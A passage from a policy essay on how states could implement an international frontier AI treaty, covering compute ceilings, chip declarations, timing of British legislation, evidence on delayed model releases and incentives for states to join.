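2. Owners declare every cluster above the treaty's limit, and importers and exporters declare every AI chip they move. Without the import records, a state could go over the ceiling through many small purchases and never notice.
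3. A named contact office collects the declarations, sends them to the treaty body and can demand answers from chip owners. One official in an existing ministry could do this.
4. Treaty inspectors may enter any site with AI chips.
5. Customs officers may not release chips that would take the country over the ceiling until the full law is in force.

The old nuclear protocol is the reason for including the fourth provision, even though inspectors might never visit most of these states.

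The state could put off the rest of the minimum law until it was needed. It wouldn't need its own licensing experts, because under the MIRI draft the international agency reviews reportable runs. The contact office would only have to forward the few applications. The state could also do without a power to stop a run immediately. With 80 chips, an illegal run would take about five weeks to reach even the post-training limit, which should give a court time to order a halt.

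The fifth provision is stricter than a duty to give notice. Six months' notice was somewhat useful for reactors, which take years to build, but a company could install 1,000 chips within weeks of delivery, while a parliament might need more than a year to pass the full law. Exporting states should apply the same rule and refuse the shipment until the treaty body confirms that the importing state's law is in force. A government that wanted a data centre would then have a reason to legislate quickly.

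### Could developers move to exempt states?

One objection to the short law is that a developer that wanted to avoid licences and national inspectors would move to a state that has it. The prohibition would still apply there, but a single ministry official would struggle to enforce it against a large company.

The developer would still need chips in that state, and moving them there would warn other governments. The MIRI draft's rule on transfers would give those governments 14 days' notice before 1,000 chips moved. The chips would then need another 29 days to reach the cap, so the treaty body would have at least six weeks to act. A run on 100,000 chips would reach the cap in about seven hours, so nearly all the warning would have to come before the chips were switched on. But a site that large would need well over 100 megawatts of electricity, and few states with hardly any chips could supply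 that without months of visible construction.

The warning depends on people declaring transfers truthfully. The men charged in Singapore allegedly gave false destinations for their servers, and a small state's customs service might find such a lie harder to detect. A country that makes AI chips but stayed outside the treaty could also supply an exempt state without telling anyone. The treaty body would need an accurate count of the chips already in each state, because those would never appear in a transfer report. Somebody would also have to read the reports and be able to block a shipment within 14 days.

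A developer might also spread its chips among several exempt states. Thirteen states with 80 chips each would together have 1,040, enough to reach the cap in about four weeks if one company could use them all at once. The treaty body should therefore add up small holdings by owner and by user as well as by country, and apply the full rules to any company whose total exceeds the ceiling.

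## Whether to legislate before the treaty or after it

A state with no frontier AI law could pass one before a treaty exists or wait until governments agree on a text. It could also pass a law now but delay its licensing powers until the treaty takes effect. Much of the public argument about timing has taken place in Britain, where the government promised legislation in 2024 but has not introduced a bill.

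### Legislating now

Supporters of an early law can argue as follows:

1. A treaty may require a party to control training from its first day.
2. A regulator takes years to build, because it has to recruit experts and learn how to review training runs.
3. Governments might agree on a treaty faster than that, especially after a serious accident.
4. A state that waits for the text will therefore join late or break its promises.
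5. It should pass its law and set up its regulator now.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield proposes that national rules come first and that an international agency then harmonise and monitor them. He expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, which is a good reason to start early.

Good evidence supports the second premise. The Emirati nuclear regulator took nearly three years to issue its first reactor licence, and many parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention took far longer just to pass the laws implementing it.

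The third premise is a guess. Treaties can come quickly. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere took effect less than three months after negotiators met in Moscow, though earlier talks had gone on for years. The AI talks have been slower. The planned channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents was still not operating in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). But a government can have reason to start early even if it doesn't expect a treaty soon. If a regulator takes three years to build and a treaty could arrive in four, the government has only a year to spare.

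Some supporters also expect an early law to help business and diplomacy. Centre Think Tank's *AI leadership requires legislation* (2025) argues that without clear statutory rules Britain could lose investors' trust and its influence over global norms, while the EU's AI Act becomes the standard. The point about influence is plausible because a government with a working licensing system could offer it to negotiators as a model.

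Waiting for a treaty may not keep domestic law simple either. Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warns in Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* that "wait and see" turns into "whack-a-mole". According to the same article, the government has said it needs new acts for areas including frontier AI, copyright and chatbots. A law implementing the treaty would then have to fit around several narrow statutes.

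### Waiting for the text

Narayan, the British AI minister, defended the government's reliance on voluntary testing before MPs in July 2026. According to the Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), his argument was roughly:

1. The aim is to assess the most capable models, and reduce their risks, before companies release them.
2. AISI can already do this because of its expertise. As far as he knew, no country outside the United States had such access through a statute.
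3. The access is "very tenuous", so the government should be careful about changing a method that works.
4. Britain cannot stop American or Chinese models from spreading.
5. It should therefore switch to a statute only if that would produce a better result.

The Liberal Democrat MP Charlie Maynard replied that the access was already inadequate. He said AISI had been unable to verify the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and had produced only interim results on two Anthropic models because it had too little time. Narayan disputed this and offered to send the committee details of a "pretty full set of evaluations".

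Narayan may have been right, but his first three premises concern the testing of finished models. A licence for training runs on British chips wouldn't affect AISI's access to models trained in the United States, unless American companies retaliated. The fourth premise is a better argument for a treaty than for waiting. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* similarly argues that the proposed British "kill switch" would work only with international agreement on when and how to use it.

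Narayan said in August that ministers would consider a law if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The following month, a government spokesperson said nobody should assume the existing framework will always be sufficient, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). But if ministers waited until the voluntary system failed, Parliament would only then start work on a law, and the regulator would be set up years later.

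Supporters of waiting also argue that a national law might use different thresholds and definitions from the treaty, and that it might reduce investment in the country or its access to models. A government could avoid most of the first problem by putting the thresholds in regulations rather than in the law itself. The strength of the second argument depends on evidence about how companies respond to rules.

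### Passing powers that start with the treaty

An enabling law gives ministers powers and leaves the details, and sometimes the starting date, until later. The argument for one is:

1. Passing an act is slow, but ministers can make regulations fairly quickly.
2. Almost any serious treaty would need an offence, a licence, a national authority and rights of entry, so parliament can write those now.
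3. The thresholds depend on the treaty, so regulations can supply them later.
4. If one country required licences alone, it would burden its own developers and leave foreign ones free.
5. Parliament should therefore pass the powers now and let licensing begin when the treaty takes effect.

Britain has a close precedent for legislating first. Parliament passed the Nuclear Explosions (Prohibition and Inspections) Act in March 1998 to implement the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and let ministers choose when the act would take effect. Britain ratified the treaty the next month. The treaty is still not in force because several states that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so.

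Ministers also use enabling powers for AI. Telecompaper reports that the October amendment on AI cyber incidents leaves much to later regulations. In March the government asked the House of Lords for a power to amend the Online Safety Act to deal with illegal AI-generated content. De Wolfe reports in *Lords vote will make it illegal to supply AI chatbots that promote* that the minister, Lord Hanson, defended the broad wording, saying that AI changes fast and "flexibility is essential". Baroness Kidron replied that the amendment "creates powers, but offers no promise of protection", and objected to letting one person in one department rewrite rules that Parliament had debated for years.

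Kidron's objection would apply to a careless treaty law too. Votes in both Houses on the regulations would not fully answer it, because Lord Hanson's plan already included them. The act itself would have to limit each power. It should also make licensing start automatically when the treaty binds the country, because otherwise a minister could delay licensing indefinitely. The Easter Act 1928, which would fix the date of Easter, has gone almost a century without a starting order.

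A dormant law could also leave the country with no trained staff, since nobody recruits reviewers for licences that don't exist. So only the licences and the treaty's ban should wait. The national authority should open at once, and developers and data-centre operators should begin declaring large training runs and chip clusters. Declarations would cost companies much less than licences and would give the authority several years of practice. If the treaty never came, parliament could vote to start licensing anyway or repeal the unused powers.

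With those changes, an enabling law is the best of the three choices for a state whose parliament is slow to pass laws. It keeps most of the benefit of legislating early and delays the most expensive duties until other countries have them too.

### Is an empty statute book an advantage?

A government might claim that having no frontier AI law is an advantage, because it has nothing to repeal or align and can copy the treaty directly. The EU's experience gives this some support. In the University of Exeter's *EU’s AI “guardrails” cannot absorb rapid changes in technology, study warns*, Dr Trein describes the EU's framework as so cumbersome and politically demanding that it has already proved difficult to adjust.

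A state that already has an AI law usually has to add far more than it removes to comply with a treaty, so having no law is not much of an advantage. South Korea would have to drop two vague conditions from its safety rule and narrow an exemption. Like Britain, it would also have to create the ban, the licence, the operators' declarations and the treaty inspectors' right of entry. South Africa is among the countries with the least AI law, yet it is not among the best prepared for a treaty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found no rules there on general-purpose models, and the government withdrew its draft AI policy in April 2026.

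Preparation also depends on people and institutions. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) assesses countries' readiness by their legislation, safety institutes, coordinating bodies, audits, technical standards and safety research. Britain does well on some of these without a frontier statute. But its experts might not be available to a licensing authority, because the Tony Blair Institute and others want AISI to stay out of regulation. Staff who don't belong to a statutory body also depend on how ministers organise the government. Mondaq reports that the department that proposed the cyber bill no longer exists, and another department has taken over the bill and added 64 amendments.

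The argument for waiting is stronger on definitions. The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a private member's bill in Britain, would ban AI that can seriously damage national security by neutralising or circumventing the authorities, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026). A developer could hardly know before training whether a model would fit that description. A state that waited and copied a treaty's FLOP threshold would have a clearer law.

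Copying works only if the treaty's terms are complete, though. The EU passed duties for high-risk AI and left the technical standards to two outside bodies, which missed their 2025 deadline. eTrade for all explains that companies would have had to comply in August 2026 with no agreed method for doing so. The European Commission proposed a delay of up to 16 months, which the EU later adopted. A treaty could have the same problem if it set a FLOP limit without an agreed way to count the operations. In that case, a state whose early law refers to the treaty's definitions would be no worse off than a state with no law.

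Political support is the weakest part of the claim. States often lack a frontier AI law because ministers could not or would not get one passed, and those reasons may outlast the signing of a treaty. Computer Weekly's article says that the British government was expected to have a draft bill ready at the end of 2024 and a consultation in late 2025, and that neither had appeared by spring 2026. A treaty might change some minds by assuring politicians that competitors face the same rules, but the government would still have to draft the bill and find time for it in Parliament.

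### Delayed releases in Britain and the EU

The best data on whether regulation reduces a country's access to AI models come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. It covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each model reached the EU and Britain later than the United States, or never, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

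| Finding | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | About 26% | About 15% |
| Delay to the highest-ranked model of the time | 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus | None |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

The percentages come to about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in Britain, which matches the study's total of 68 after rounding. The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of these to regulation and nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power. The main regulatory cause was data protection law, especially its rules on training with personal data.

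Smith uses the 7 per cent figure to argue against the new British powers over AI companies. It is weak evidence against them, because companies delayed those releases when Britain had no frontier AI law. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports a more relevant result, finding no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed releases. That result is also provisional, because the act's duties for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the period studied, and regulators could not enforce them until August 2026.

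The study has other limits. GovAI did not put it through formal peer review, and companies don't always give their real reasons in public. It also gives a minor image tool the same weight as a flagship model. Most importantly, it measures where companies release models, so it can't show whether a licence would change where they train them.

Still, the researchers' comparison of Britain and the EU is useful for drafting a treaty law. The two have similar data protection rules, and GovAI thinks the EU saw more delays because its regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they applied to language models. An authority that published its licensing criteria early might therefore prevent some delays without weakening the law. John Lidiard, one of the researchers, told Markeviciute (2026, *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*) that policymakers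 should take lost access into account when they design AI rules, but he did not say they should avoid making rules.

A country can also lose access to AI models without passing a law. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos, offline worldwide three days after Fable's public release, according to CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026). GovAI concludes that American national-security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation is.

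### Did Washington delay the British bill?

Labour first planned a narrow bill that would have required companies to submit large language models to AISI for testing. Tech Monitor reports that ministers delayed it to align with the United States and avoid deterring AI companies, and then planned a broader bill that would also cover copyright. *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill* (Jackson, 2025) reports that Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons technology committee, gave a similar warning in March 2025.

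The government gave a different account, with a spokesperson saying that AI regulation was a priority and that ministers were refining their proposals before a consultation, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. Onwurah was inferring a motive, and neither her warning nor the press reports show how much American opinion mattered compared with the copyright dispute or the lack of parliamentary time. But the timing fits her inference, since Britain was seeking American AI investment and Vice President JD Vance had warned European governments in February of that year against deterring innovators.

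If the reports are right, they explain why Britain waited, but they don't show that waiting was wise. City AM also quotes a critic who thinks the uncertainty itself could hold back investment. The pressure should weaken if the United States joins the treaty, because a British licence would then help carry out American policy.

### Do companies move their training?

Heim and colleagues warn that developers may move to countries with weaker rules. They base this warning on incentives and don't measure how often companies move.

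*Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) found that companies seemed to run large training jobs near their main offices, suggesting that developers preferred to stay close to home. But it noted that training doesn't need constant communication with users, so a distant data centre can do the work. The Chinese engineers who rented servers in Malaysia travelled to get access to chips, but their case doesn't show that developers would move to avoid a licence.

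*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of how companies avoid AI rules, describes one way to discourage companies from relocating. The EU's AI Act can apply to a company anywhere if people in the EU are meant to use its system's output, so a company that wants European customers gains little by moving its offices. Applying a training licence requirement to a country's own companies abroad would have a similar effect.

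A licence would probably do Britain little immediate harm. Narayan told MPs that none of the leading companies whose models AISI tests is incorporated or trains its models in Britain. The remark is odd, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. If he is right about training, a licence could drive away little existing frontier work, though it could still affect future investment. Narayan also said he had negotiated for 100,000 AI chips to come to Britain, which could be enough for frontier training if they were used together.

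### Why would a state without rules join?

A state that stays outside the treaty could attract developers who dislike licences, while other countries bear much of the risk. Its lack of rules would become more valuable as more states joined. The treaty therefore has to offer such a state something it cannot easily get elsewhere.

Advanced chips are the most promising incentive. Belfield's proposed "Secure Chips Agreement" would reserve them for certified states, as would the certification scheme of Trager and colleagues. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) suggests a similar restriction, along with technical help for members in managing their AI systems. Belfield points out that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each export-controlled nuclear good has 6 to 59 manufacturers. A small group of exporting countries could therefore enforce the restriction.

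*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that shared export controls would be hard to protect against a member that later decided to break them. Chips already delivered would also keep working. Exporters might control how some of those chips are used through the companies that run the data centres. Veld and Baker (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, reviewed 775 data-centre projects outside the United States and estimated that American companies operate 48 per cent of them by investment value. The estimate is rough because it relies on public information and uses investment as a proxy for computing power. The US government could order these American companies to follow the treaty's rules even in a country that had not joined.

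Treaty members could also restrict trade in AI products. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) compares this to aviation, where countries close their airspace to flights from places that lack international safety certification. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites research finding that treaties work better when they concern trade or finance and include enforcement. This incentive would matter most to a state like the UAE, whose data centres serve many foreign customers, and less to India, which has a huge market of its own.

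Safety testing could attract states to a treaty if they are worried about AI but have no experts of their own. If Narayan is right that Britain is the only country outside the United States to test the leading companies' models before release, almost every other government would gain from one that shared the results. Poorer states may care more about chips. The declaration that 88 countries endorsed in Delhi in February 2026 included plans for selling them chips at "fair prices", according to Antena 3's *Cel mai mare acord din istorie privind Inteligența Artificială a fost semnat* (2026).

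American policy works against most of these incentives. The United States joined the Delhi declaration only after the text described its guidelines as voluntary and non-binding. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has also opposed frontier AI rules in American states. In November, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Qatar, the UAE and Israel joined the United States in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. According to VOA, the signatories promise to work together against theft and smuggling but make no promise to regulate training. A Gulf state can therefore have good relations with the main supplier of AI chips without passing a frontier AI law.

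Other governments want more. In September, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the EU launched a call for control of frontier models, asking for mandatory testing and suggesting a UN body that could verify compliance, according to The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026). Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UAE signed it, while the United States and China did not. Signing did not commit any government to pass a law, but a government that has asked for mandatory testing will find it harder to explain why it doesn't require testing at home.

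Without the United States, the other parties would struggle to make access to chips conditional on joining the treaty. Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips and a Dutch company makes the machines used to produce them, but neither the Taiwanese nor the Dutch government is likely to cut off a country that the United States wants to supply. If the United States did join, a state that needed three years to pass a law and build a regulator might go that long without new chips, while one that had already done both could keep importing them. The countries most eager to attract developers would then have the strongest reason to legislate early.
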